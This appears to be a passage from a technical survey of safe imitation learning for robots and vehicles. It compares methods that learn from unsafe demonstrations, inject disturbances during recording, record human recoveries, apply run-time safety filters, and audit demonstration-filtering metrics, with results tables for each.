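In a separate test on two tasks, UNIQ also had a lower cost than a policy cloned only from safe demonstrations. This is the most direct evidence that unsafe demonstrations can provide information that safe ones don't. However, UNIQ often gets less reward, so some of the reduction in cost may come from attempting less of the task.

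### SafeMIL: inferring a cost from whole trajectories

SafeMIL also starts with unsafe and unlabeled trajectories, with no rewards or step costs. The experiments use 50 unsafe trajectories and 200 unlabeled ones. The method is named after multiple-instance learning, which uses labels on groups of items, called bags, when the individual items have no labels.

Each training step draws two bags of $K$ trajectories, one from the unsafe set and one from the unlabeled set. A neural network $\hat c$ assigns every state–action pair a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its trajectories:

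$$\text{Score}(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

The discount $\gamma=0.99$ gives later steps slightly less weight. Training then adjusts the network so that the unsafe bag scores higher than the unlabeled one, using the same formula that Haroon and Fleming applied to pairs of clips.

Nobody has to mark the harmful step. State–action pairs that occur mainly in unsafe trajectories get a high cost because that helps separate the bags.

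The method uses bags because a single unlabeled trajectory may be as unsafe as the labeled one, so comparing the two can be misleading. If 10% of the unlabeled trajectories are safe, a bag of 16 contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1-0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. A bag of 128, the size used in the main experiments, almost always contains one.

Burnwal and colleagues prove that the unsafe bag has the higher cost with this probability, provided that all unsafe trajectories have about the same cost. The probability can be substantially lower if their costs vary. For example, if only 1% of the unlabeled trajectories are safe, the formula gives 72% for bags of 128. But if safe trajectories have a cost of 10 and unsafe ones average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, the probability is only about 59%, because one safe trajectory hardly changes an average over 128.

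To save computation, SafeMIL fills the bags with short pieces of trajectories, 5 steps long on speed-limit tasks and 10 on navigation tasks. Some labels are then wrong, since a 10-step piece of an unsafe trajectory may contain nothing unsafe. Suppose 10% of the pieces from unsafe trajectories include a contact, compared with 4% of the unlabeled pieces. If one piece of each kind is compared, the piece from the unsafe trajectory includes a contact and the other doesn't less than 10% of the time. With bags of 128, the unsafe bag averages about 13 pieces with a contact, compared with about 5 in the unlabeled bag, and has more of them in about 96% of draws. Wrong labels therefore weaken the signal without reversing it, as long as the labeled trajectories are worse on average.

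Finally, SafeMIL clones the unlabeled trajectories, each with the weight

$$w(\tau)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

With the $\beta=0.5$ used in the experiments, a trajectory with an estimated cost of 3 gets about 2% of the weight of one with a cost of 1, so the method is close to whole-trajectory filtering in practice. The 50 unsafe trajectories help to sort the archive, but they never enter the policy's loss, so the policy doesn't learn from them which errors are dangerous.

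### SafeMIL's results

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on six DSRL tasks, so the demonstrators were again trained agents. They drew the unsafe trajectories from the least safe quarter of each dataset and the safe ones from the safest quarter. Leaving out the middle half makes the sorting easier than it would be in a real archive with many borderline drives.

The baselines included plain cloning, SafeDICE and a variant of T-REX that learns a reward ranking every unlabeled trajectory above every unsafe one. The table gives each policy's average cost minus the average cost of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs.

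| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | T-REX variant | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (speed limit) | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| PointCircle2 (navigation) | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

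SafeMIL did best on the speed-limit tasks, where cost follows the harmful action almost immediately. It kept at least 87% of the reference policy's reward on all six tasks. On PointButton1 it was no safer than plain cloning, and its average cost in the worst fifth of its runs was higher than any other method's.

The paper's main result, a median performance 3.7 times better than the best baseline, should be interpreted with some care. The underlying ratios compare distances from the reference policy, so they become very large when SafeMIL comes close to it. On Ant, for example, the ratio is about 30.

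Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting single steps by $1-\hat c(s,a)$ instead of whole trajectories. This did slightly better on Swimmer and slightly worse on PointGoal1. The results show that 50 warnings can help someone who has no other labels. They don't show that warnings work better than filtering with complete labels, because SafeMIL wasn't compared with BC-Safe, the policy cloned from known safe trajectories.

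### OSIL: a cost on the policy's own actions

OSIL, by the same researchers, drops the division into safe and unsafe groups. Its unlabeled set includes DSRL trajectories with fairly high reward at every level of cost. It learns a cost from comparisons between unsafe and unlabeled pieces, much as SafeMIL does, and also trains the network to represent neighboring steps similarly. Without the second objective, costs rose on five of the six tasks.

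The larger difference is in how the policy uses the learned cost. SafeMIL mostly copies trajectories with a low estimated cost. OSIL copies all of the unlabeled trajectories and adds a penalty for the actions the policy itself would choose:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The critic $Q_c$ estimates the discounted cost of taking an action and then following the policy, and $s_0$ is a starting state drawn from the data. If the starting states include the approach to the truck, the penalty can push the policy toward steering wide, even though the demonstrations average 10 degrees.

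A critic can also account for delayed harm. With a discount of 0.99 per frame, harm scored as 1 that occurs 13 frames after a failure to brake still counts as 0.88 at the moment of the failure. But the critic learns only from recorded steps, so its estimate for an action that nobody tried is an extrapolation.

The weight $\alpha$ adapts during training. If the expected cost of the policy's actions is 1 unit higher than that of the demonstrators' actions, $\alpha$ rises to 2.7 times its base value. If it is 1 unit lower, $\alpha$ falls to 0.37 times its base value, which gives imitation more influence.

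On the same six tasks as SafeMIL, OSIL outperformed the best baseline by a factor of nearly 2.8 overall. The baselines included plain cloning, SafeDICE and preference learning, but not SafeMIL or BC-Safe. To check the learned cost, Burnwal and colleagues replaced it with the true cost. This made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks and improved the results on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, policies trained with the learned cost were safe but earned less reward than those trained with the true cost, probably because the learned cost also penalized some harmless behavior.

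### TraC: training away from whole trajectories

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* introduces TraC, which uses unsafe trajectories directly in the policy's loss. TraC requires a reward and a safety label for every trajectory. It classifies the safe trajectories with the highest rewards as desirable, and the safe trajectories with the lowest rewards and all unsafe ones as undesirable.

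The simplest approach would be to raise the log-probability of desirable actions and lower that of undesirable ones. But a log-probability has no lower limit. Lowering an action's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the loss as much as lowering it from 100% to 10%, so training can keep suppressing actions that are already rare, which makes training unstable.

TraC instead scores each trajectory by comparing the policy with a reference policy, a clone of the whole dataset:

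$$\psi(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\psi)$ for a desirable trajectory and $-\log(1-\sigma(\psi))$ for an undesirable one, where $\sigma(\psi)=1/(1+e^{-\psi})$. The slope of the undesirable term is $\sigma(\psi)$, which is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. The slope falls to 0.007 at $\psi=-5$, so the term has little further effect once the policy has clearly moved away from the trajectory.

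The table compares TraC with BC-Safe on the 38 DSRL tasks. Each cell gives normalized reward, then normalized cost.

| Simulator | BC-Safe | TraC |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.52 |
| MetaDrive | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

TraC earned more reward in all three simulators but was clearly safer in only one. Unlike BC-Safe, it also uses rewards to select and weight trajectories, so the unsafe trajectories may account for only part of the gain.

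An ablation on three tasks compared training on undesirable trajectories, desirable trajectories, and both. Policies trained only on undesirable trajectories earned very little reward, and on AntCircle, where a four-legged robot runs in a circle, they also had a very high cost. Policies trained only on desirable trajectories earned high rewards with fairly low cost, and training on both sets worked best.

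TraC also depends on starting from the reference policy. Without that step, the average reward in BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the normalized cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Unsafe examples seem to help mainly by correcting a policy that can already do the task.

### PreSa: safe and unsafe segments

PreSa, the method for which Gong and colleagues used BC-Safe-Seg as a baseline, applies a similar idea to labeled segments. It computes the score $\psi$ for a segment $x$ and subtracts the average score of all segments, $z_{\text{ref}}$, to get a utility $u(x)=\psi(x)-z_{\text{ref}}$. The safety loss is

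$$L_{\text{safety}}=\lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{safe}}\big[1-\sigma(u(x))\big]+\lambda_u\,\mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{unsafe}}\big[1-\sigma(-u(x))\big].$$

The weights $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_u$ balance the safe and unsafe segments. Before weighting, an unsafe segment with a utility of 2 contributes a loss of 0.88, one with a utility of −2 contributes 0.12, and no segment can contribute more than 1. The loss curve is steepest at a utility of zero, where training starts, and nearly flat at both extremes. A mislabeled segment that strongly conflicts with the rest of the data therefore has limited influence, but so does a correctly labeled unsafe segment if the policy strongly favors the dangerous behavior.

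The full method also learns which of two segments earns more reward, while requiring the policy to separate safe segments from unsafe ones at a set level. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising that level from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the normalized cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward only from 0.60 to 0.54.

PreSa stayed within budget on 14 of the 17 representative tasks that Gong and colleagues report, BC-Safe on 13 and BC-Safe-Seg on 7. Training on unsafe segments seems to make up for much of what segment filtering loses, although the reward comparisons may also have helped. Delayed harm remains a problem, because PreSa makes a wrong turn more likely if the segment containing it ends before the contact. This may be why PreSa exceeded the budget on both CarButton tasks, and by more than BC-Safe-Seg did.

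Gong and colleagues also had people label segments of simulated driving and judge the resulting policies. The judges rated 87% of PreSa's drives as safe at an intersection and 83% on a U-turn, compared with 80% and 73% for a policy trained on people's overall preferences, without separate safety labels. Each policy had 10 test drives on each task for each of three training runs, so the difference is about five drives out of 60.

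### Behavior Uncloning: redirecting a trained policy

A robot may learn an unsafe habit before anyone objects to it. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that sometimes hands over a knife handle-first and sometimes blade-first because its training data contained both. The paper's method, MoRE (mode redirection), changes which of these behaviors the policy chooses without retraining it from scratch.

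MoRE first trains a small classifier to recognize the mode from the policy's internal features or its predicted actions. It then freezes the classifier and adjusts the policy with two losses. A retain loss continues ordinary cloning on the desired demonstrations. A redirect loss takes moments from the undesired ones and raises the probability that the classifier assigns to the acceptable modes $S$:

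$$L_{\text{redirect}}=-\log\sum_{m\in S}q(m\mid x),$$

where $q$ is the classifier's output for sample $x$. If the classifier rates a moment as 55% handle-first, the loss is 0.60; at 90%, it is 0.11.

The redirect loss applies only where the classifier assigns the undesired mode a probability below one half. This is usually early in the motion, when the arm can still follow either mode. Later, redirection is more likely to spoil the motion than to change the mode. When Wang and colleagues removed this restriction on one task, the success rate fell from 80.7% to 72.7%.

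In the simulated tasks, the modes were harmless alternatives such as passing an obstacle on the left or right. A trial counts as a success only if the robot completes the task in the desired mode. The last column gives results for policies trained from scratch only on demonstrations of the desired mode.

| Task | Original policy | After MoRE | Filtered and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 50.0% | 98.3% | 100% |
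| Pushing around a wall | 37.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Pushing between pillars (four routes) | 21.5% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| Walking robot choosing a route | 50.0% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Pushing around a wall, with $\pi_{0.5}$ | 41.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |

MoRE nearly matched retraining on three of these tasks but did much worse on the other two. The gap was even larger with $\pi_{0.5}$ and a single permitted route between the pillars, where MoRE reached 59.0% and retraining reached 80.5%.

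MoRE needs less training than filtering, which requires a full training run for every new choice of modes. Each MoRE edit took fewer than 500 training steps. MoRE can also work without the original demonstrations if someone labels the policy's own rollouts, although success on the T-shaped block then fell to 88.0%. Neither MoRE nor filtering slows the robot down afterwards, whereas a method that steers the policy at run time made each decision take about 8.5 times as long.

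An ablation on the walking robot tested the retain and redirect losses separately. Using only the retain loss, which amounts to brief extra training on filtered data, left success at 49.0%. Using only the redirect loss reduced success to 27.0%, and the robot completed the task by any route in 53.0% of trials. Undesired examples were therefore necessary for a quick edit, but full retraining reached 100% success without them.

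The clearest safety test is the knife handover on a real robot arm. After the edit, the robot completed 15 of 20 handovers, but only 12 were handle-first and the other three were presumably blade-first. That is not good enough for a kitchen. Wang and colleagues describe MoRE as a way to control modes, not as a certified safety layer.

### Missing dangers and missing alternatives

A set of warnings protects only against the dangers it contains. If one kind of accident makes up 2% of all accidents, a random set of 50 accidents will miss it 36% of the time. SafeMIL may then give that kind of accident a low cost and copy it from the unlabeled data. BC-Safe avoids this gap when it has complete safety labels, because it drops every over-budget episode whatever the cause.

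Burnwal and colleagues found that OSIL became less safe on PointCircle2 as they reduced the number of unsafe trajectories from 50 to 5, although it still beat the baselines. They also tried unsafe sets of trajectories with high cost and low reward, which can go wrong in many more ways, such as circling or heading away from the goal. None of the methods they tested learned a safe policy from these sets. They add that the biases of the people who choose the examples can affect what the policy learns to avoid.

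Even a well-chosen warning doesn't specify the safe action. TraC measures an action's log-probability by its negative squared distance from the policy's output, so an undesirable example pushes the output directly away from the recorded action. The example of the driver who steered 7 degrees and hit the truck pushes a policy that steers 8 degrees toward 9, which is safer, but pushes one that steers 6 degrees toward 5, further into the truck. Only the safe examples at 10 degrees pull both policies the right way. This may help explain why policies trained only on undesirable trajectories did so badly.

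Labeling whole trajectories causes another problem, because most of an unsafe trajectory may be good. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of UNIQ. If a driver makes a mistake at step 150 of 200, TraC pushes the policy away from the first 149 steps too. Safe demonstrations of the same steps can offset this. But if only the unsafe driver started on a wet road, the policy learns to avoid the only wet-road driving in the dataset, which is worse than deleting the trajectory.

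An engineer who truncates an unsafe demonstration could keep the beginning as an example to copy and use only the stretch around the harmful action as a warning. HELP already extracts such segments from robot rollouts, but Zhai and colleagues found no reliable way to use failure segments as negative examples with their training objective. MoRE's classifier might make this possible, since it works with $\pi_{0.5}$, the same kind of policy that HELP trains. It would still need demonstrations of a safe alternative, starting from situations where the robot can still choose it.

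## Covering the states near danger

Cutting unsafe demonstrations short removes the states just before harm, and careful demonstrators rarely reach those states. A policy trained on the remaining data may have no examples of how to get out of danger.

In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 50 successful robot demonstrations for each of four tabletop tasks. The policy completed 37.5% of trials from a normal start but none from a failed state, which suggests how much covering such states can matter.

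An engineer can fill the gap in the data near danger by pushing demonstrators toward dangerous states during recording, or by recording how people rescue a robot from its mistakes. Alternatively, the engineer can leave the gap and add a run-time filter.

### Pushing the demonstrator toward danger

In SAFE-GIL, a computer adds a disturbance to every command the demonstrator gives:

$$a^G_t=\pi^*(s_t)+d^*(s_t;\bar d_t),\qquad \bar d_t\sim U(0,\bar d_{\max}).$$

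The demonstrator chooses $\pi^*(s_t)$, but the machine executes $a^G_t$. The disturbance $d^*$ moves the machine toward failure as fast as the limit $\bar d_t$ allows, according to the reachability value described earlier. The software draws a new limit at every step, so some disturbances are mild and others severe.

The dataset stores the demonstrator's own action, not the disturbed one. Suppose a driver steers 10 degrees left around a parked truck and the disturbance subtracts 3 degrees. The car turns 7 degrees, but the dataset pairs the scene with 10 degrees. The car is then too close to the truck, so the driver steers 16 degrees, and the dataset records that correction too. If it stored the executed 7 degrees instead, the clone would learn to steer too little and hit the truck.

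Ciftci and colleagues tested this on a small quadrotor, which a human pilot flew with a game controller to record five demonstrations on two obstacle layouts. They then flew each policy five times in each of four layouts, two of them new. The plain clone crashed in 11 of the 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL policy in none. With only 20 flights, the SAFE-GIL policy's true collision rate could be as high as about 14%.

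Computing the disturbance on a grid becomes impractical beyond five or six state dimensions. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, use sampling instead. At each step, their method, MPC-SafeGIL, simulates hundreds of random action sequences and records how close each comes to failure. It averages the safest ones, takes the first action $w^*$ of the result, and pushes the other way:

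$$d^*=-\bar d\,\operatorname{sign}(w^*).$$

If the best escape is to turn left, the disturbance turns the machine right. This needs only a simulator, not equations of motion.

The approximation is fairly rough. On a simple car model, Qiu and colleagues compared their disturbances with those from the grid and found a mean squared error of 0.19. Both methods push with a strength of 0.5 in one of two directions, so the squared error is 1 wherever they push in opposite directions. They therefore seem to have disagreed in about 19% of the states tested.

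The sampled disturbances still helped when a programmed planner supplied quadrotor demonstrations in simulation. The policy trained with them avoided collisions in 73% of simulated flights, compared with 41% for plain cloning. In real flights, it succeeded in 9 of 12 and the plain clone in 3 of 12. The plain clone often backed away from an obstacle and then kept flying backward even when the way ahead was clear, because its training data contained little backward flight. The disturbed planner had to back away more often, so its recordings also included examples of moving forward again.

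The strength of the disturbances is difficult to choose in advance. The next table shows failure rates for three simulated machines, all with programmed demonstrators. Failure means a collision or, for the aircraft, leaving the runway. The disturbance limits are fractions of the strongest possible command.

| Machine | Method | Disturbance limits tested | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | SAFE-GIL | 20%, 40%, 60% | 19%, 11%, 7% |
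| Taxiing aircraft | SAFE-GIL | 10%, 30%, 50% | 66%, 63%, 11% |
| Four-legged robot | MPC-SafeGIL | 30%, 50%, 70% | 37%, 34%, 19% |

Stronger disturbances consistently made the policies safer, but for the aircraft almost all of the benefit came from the last increase. They also made the policies somewhat worse at the task. For example, the aircraft's mean squared distance from the centerline rose by nearly half between the weakest and strongest settings. Both groups warn that a large enough disturbance pushes the demonstrator into a state from which no correction can recover.

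The direction of the push matters as well as its size. On the wheeled robot, safety did not improve with random noise or with DART, which matches the noise to the policy's typical errors. Random errors rarely add up to a push toward an obstacle.

Both methods require a definition of failure, some model of how the machine moves, and a demonstrator who can counteract the disturbance. Nobody should disturb a car this way with a driver in it on a real road, so the approach suits simulators and cheap machines under remote control. *SAFE-GIL* suggests adding a safety filter during recording to prevent failures the demonstrator can't. If a recording still ends in a crash, an engineer can truncate it with the reachability rule described earlier. The earlier steps remain useful because their labels come from the demonstrator, not from the disturbance.

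*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) spares the demonstrator this work. After the demonstration, it adds noise to the recorded states and generates trajectories that lead back to the original recording. Its experiments used a programmed demonstrator, so they don't show how well the method works with human demonstrators.

Some states worth covering don't look dangerous. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scores each state by how much the worst small error there would raise the chance of failure. In a simulated hammering task, the score peaks while the gripper lines up with the handle, before it touches anything. If the hammer later falls, a cut with a long margin before the fall could remove this alignment, even if the demonstrator did it well.

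### Recording recoveries

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) collect recoveries while a policy is running. When failure looks close, a person uses virtual-reality controllers to take over a two-armed robot. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar state, using a heat map of where the grippers usually were in the original demonstrations, and then completes the current subtask. The episode ends there, even if the rest of the task is unfinished.

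Training uses only the human part of these episodes, as in HG-DAgger. It also uses whole episodes in which the robot succeeded without help, which HG-DAgger does not.

Going back is usually easier than finishing from an awkward position. For example, a robot hanging a shirt can lay it back on the table in many ways, but to finish it has to get the hanger into the collar. Going back also lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and every retreat works, the robot succeeds within three attempts 94% of the time. This only helps with reversible failures, since a robot that has broken a glass can't retry.

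*Rewind-IL* (2026), an automatic system that returns a failing robot to a stored checkpoint, provides evidence that it matters which state the robot returns to. When the researchers used the failure signal to choose the rewind point instead of using the checkpoints, success under disturbances fell to the same level as with no recovery. The robot was stopping on the same path that had led to the failure. Cutting a demonstration just before the visible harm has much the same problem.

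The episode ends after the correction because continuing would start the next subtask from a state the person helped produce. The policy might never reach that state on its own, so recording from there would use up the operator's time without helping much. Ending early leaves more time for the subtask that is failing. Once the policy can complete that subtask, later rounds record the next one from states the policy does reach.

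Hu and colleagues tested this rule on a simulated assembly task. As data accumulated, success rose faster when episodes ended after the takeover than when they continued. Neither version required the operator to return to a familiar state first, so the comparison isolates the effect of stopping.

On a real shirt-hanging task, the full RaC method reached 78.3% success in 60 trials with five hours of data. An earlier project reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours, nearly 18 times as much. The two projects used different robots and policies, so the method may not account for the whole difference. A more reliable estimate comes from Hu and colleagues' own laboratory, where RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as recording full demonstrations.

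Ordinary datasets contain few recoveries. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found a recovery in only 3.7% of episodes. When people could correct the robot however they liked, they still mostly pushed the task forward, recording three to ten times as many frames of that as of going back. Under RaC's rules, the ratio was between one and two.

These results measure success rather than safety. In later rounds, RaC policies that made more recoveries in their successful episodes also had higher success rates. But each recovery follows something that went wrong, and each further attempt is another chance for the robot to break something.

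The main drawback of recording recoveries is the labor. To record one on a robot, someone has to create or wait for a failure, check it, steer the robot out of it and reset the scene. Ge and colleagues had people arrange failures on a table and fix them with their own hands while a camera recorded their view. This produced more than ten times as many usable recoveries per hour as recording on a robot.

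Human hand movements differ from robot actions, however. Adding 300 recoveries recorded from human hands to the 50 successful robot demonstrations gave a success rate of only 5% to 10% on three of the tasks when the robot started from a failed state. The full method therefore also uses 50 robot recoveries, and takes only the timing and size of the corrections from the hand recordings.

Hu and colleagues object that staged failures may differ from the ones a policy actually causes. That is a good reason to prefer real takeovers when mistakes have minor consequences. When a mistake could injure someone, staging or simulation is better, because waiting for a real failure is too dangerous.

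### Filtering a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tested a run-time filter on a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They trained two policies, each on 100 demonstrations by a person controlling the arm remotely. In one set, the person gripped the bag in the middle and lifted it without spilling. In the other, the person lifted it by the closed end, but the researchers had sealed the opening from the inside so nothing could fall out.

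Editing out spills could not have fixed the second set, because none of its 100 recordings contained one. If someone had recognized the bad grip and cut each recording before it, the policy would have had no examples of lifting the bag.

Before each action, the run-time filter uses a world model, a network that predicts how the action will change the scene. A classifier recognizes spilled candy, and a learned reachability value estimates whether a spill is still avoidable. If the predicted state's value is too low, a separate safety policy acts instead.

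The researchers recorded 15 successful grasps in each condition and counted an episode as a spill if even one Skittle fell out:

| Demonstrations | Spills without the filter | Spills with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted by the closed end, bag sealed | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Lifted by the middle, bag open | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The filter also made spills smaller. Three of the remaining four spills involved a single Skittle, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85% of the bag. But good demonstrations without a filter did better than bad ones with it. When people can safely demonstrate the right way, recording them doing so seems better than filtering bad demonstrations.

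The filter also took a lot of work to build. The researchers trained its world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which a person picked up the bag and spilled candy, and labeled the spills by hand. The filter worked with other colors of Skittles bag but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues say it offers no formal guarantee.

### Guarantees and slower robots

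The filter in *RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger assurance but requires more information. Before the robot executes a block of actions, the filter calculates the volume the robot could sweep through and checks it for obstacles. It also checks that the robot could come to a safe stop afterward. If either check fails, the robot follows the stopping plan that the filter verified one step earlier. The robot always has a safe plan to fall back on, provided that the model and the obstacle positions are right.

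The next table gives results for two simulated mazes and a task in which an arm moves a can through clutter. Like the diffusion policy, ACT predicts action chunks, but it uses a different network. "Safe success" means finishing without breaking any safety rule.

| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 97% |
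| Large maze, diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 95% |
| Can, diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| Can, ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% |

RAIL eliminated collisions in all four cases. The maze recordings included collisions with the walls, which helps explain the low rate of safe success there. The policies for the can task trained on 184 demonstrations that were all safe, but the diffusion policy still broke a safety rule in about a quarter of its successful trials.

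On the can task, the RAIL filter improved the diffusion policy's safe success but nearly doubled the length of its episodes, because the policy kept proposing unsafe plans. ACT's safe success fell slightly. How often a policy replans may also matter. In a wider comparison, RAIL raised safe success by an average of 9 points for diffusion policies that executed 8 actions at a time and by 2 points for those that executed 16. ACT gained 2 points with the shorter blocks and lost 7 with the longer ones. When the filter rejects a long block, it discards more good actions along with the bad one.

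Jung and colleagues gave RAIL the robot's full state and the position of every obstacle, and on a real arm they assumed that the obstacles stayed still. A filter can protect much less when its information is less accurate. Ciftci and colleagues tested a filter on a quadrotor with a model that ignored the delay between a command to tilt and the tilt. In one layout, the cloned policy still crashed in 2 of 5 flights with the filter. SAFE-GIL used the same flawed model to disturb the pilot, and its policy didn't crash. Model errors matter less during recording because they only make the disturbance less effective, and a person still supplies the correction.

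### After the filter acts

A filter that prevents every collision can still leave the robot unable to finish its task. Huang, Chang and colleagues studied this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) with two VLA models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5. A real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path.

Their filter limits how fast the gripper can approach the obstacle. If $h$ is the remaining distance, a simple version of the rule is

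$$\dot h\geq-\alpha h.$$

With $\alpha=2$ per second, a gripper 10 cm from the obstacle may approach it at up to 20 cm per second, but at 1 cm the limit is 2 cm per second. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. A policy that always heads straight for the basket can therefore end up almost stationary beside the obstacle, or off to one side, where it has no demonstrations to imitate.

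For each task, people recorded 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of one of three kinds: direct paths, curved or offset paths with nothing in the way, or paths around different sides of an obstacle. The table gives safe successes in 20 trials, first for the sponge and then for the drawer.

| Additional demonstrations | Filter | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | No | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
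| Direct path | Yes | 5%, 5% | 40%, 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 65%, 75% | 75%, 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | Yes | 75%, 90% | 75%, 90% |

Every filtered policy avoided collisions in all of its trials, so the filtered policies differed only in how often they completed the tasks. With direct demonstrations only, $\pi_{0.5}$ was safe with the filter but rarely completed the tasks. Without the filter, it had completed them in 30% and 45% of trials, colliding every time.

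The result with varied paths is perhaps the most practical, because recording them involved no danger and required no knowledge of the filter. Adding only 50 demonstrations raised safe success on the sponge task to 50% or more. Skills also carried over between tasks. After training on 100 demonstrations of avoiding an obstacle with the sponge and 100 direct demonstrations of closing the drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials.

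The filter was still needed even with better coverage. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, the policies trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of trials with familiar obstacles and 50% of trials with unfamiliar ones. For the policies trained on ways around an obstacle, the rates were 65% and 35%.

### Combining these methods with a cut

More coverage doesn't remove harmful actions that are already in the data. If 70 drivers brake in some state and 30 accelerate into a collision, adding 100 examples of braking reduces the clone's rate of accelerating from 30% to 15%. Cutting the 30 bad examples instead reduces it to zero. The demonstrator in the new recordings must also be careful, because SAFE-GIL would record a careless driver's reactions to being pushed toward a truck.

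New recordings are most useful where a cut has left a gap, such as the missing wet-road endings in the worked example at the start. In a simulator, a careful driver could start from step 140 of each of those 30 drives and record a safe ending. This would replace the 1,800 deleted steps with 9% of the original recording effort. On a real robot, someone would have to recreate each scene by hand, so it might be easier to record people taking over from the policy while it runs.

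When every demonstrator makes the same mistake, as with the sealed bag, cutting the demonstrations short can't produce a good policy. The engineer has to record the task again or rely on a filter. A filter alone may also be enough if it is accurate and the policy can continue after the filter corrects an action. Otherwise, cutting the data first should help, because a policy that proposes fewer dangerous actions triggers the filter less often.

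The endings cut from demonstrations are still worth keeping in a separate file. Nakamura and colleagues needed recordings of spills to train their world model, and the cut endings would already contain examples of harm. An engineer could use them to train the filter without training the policy on them.

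## Testing whether a filter produced a safer policy

An edit to the training data can fail in several ways. The filter may miss unsafe demonstrations, the data it keeps may still be unsafe, or the policy may do harm even though its data were clean, as the Swimmer clones did. The policy's behavior in rollouts matters most for the safety of people near the robot, but it is also the hardest to measure. Researchers therefore sometimes report how well a filter detects bad data instead, although good detection guarantees neither clean data nor a safe policy.

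### The June 2026 audit

Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, measured both the detection of flawed demonstrations and the performance of the resulting policies. The demonstrator was a scripted controller that moved a bowl to a plate in simulation. Bedi collected 16 clean demonstrations and 64 in which the gripper opened partway through the lift, dropped the bowl, and the arm finished the motion empty. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded in 3.3% of rollouts, compared with 93.3% for one trained on only the 16 clean demonstrations.

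Bedi then ranked the 80 demonstrations by each of seven quality scores, kept the top 60, trained three policies on each selection, and tested each policy in 30 rollouts. Smoothness favors steady changes in speed, and entropy favors actions that vary little. Gripper timing, which Bedi designed for this defect, favors demonstrations in which the gripper opens late. The ensemble averages smoothness and gripper timing. The other three scores compare each demonstration with known clean ones. The isolation forest detects unusual action statistics, kNN measures the distance to the nearest clean demonstrations, and trajectory alignment compares the average motion.

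The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the chance that a random clean demonstration scores higher than a random bad one. Perfect detection gives an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means bad demonstrations tend to score higher than clean ones.

| Score | AUROC, full recordings | AUROC, equal lengths | Policy success (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | 0.957 | 0.804 | 13.3% ± 16.6 |
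| Ensemble | 1.000 | 0.761 | 91.1% ± 1.6 |
| kNN | 1.000 | 0.712 | 58.9% ± 41.7 |
| Trajectory alignment | 1.000 | 0.638 | 90.0% ± 0.0 |
| Smoothness | 0.979 | 0.447 | 63.3% ± 30.7 |
| Isolation forest | 1.000 | 0.440 | 3.3% ± 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.000 | 0.280 | 77.8% ± 12.6 |

Once the recordings had equal lengths, gripper timing was the best detector of bad demonstrations, but policies trained on the data it filtered succeeded only 13.3% of the time. Bedi calls this the worst result, although the isolation forest did worse. Entropy usually ranked bad demonstrations above clean ones, yet policies trained on its filtered data reached a 77.8% success rate.

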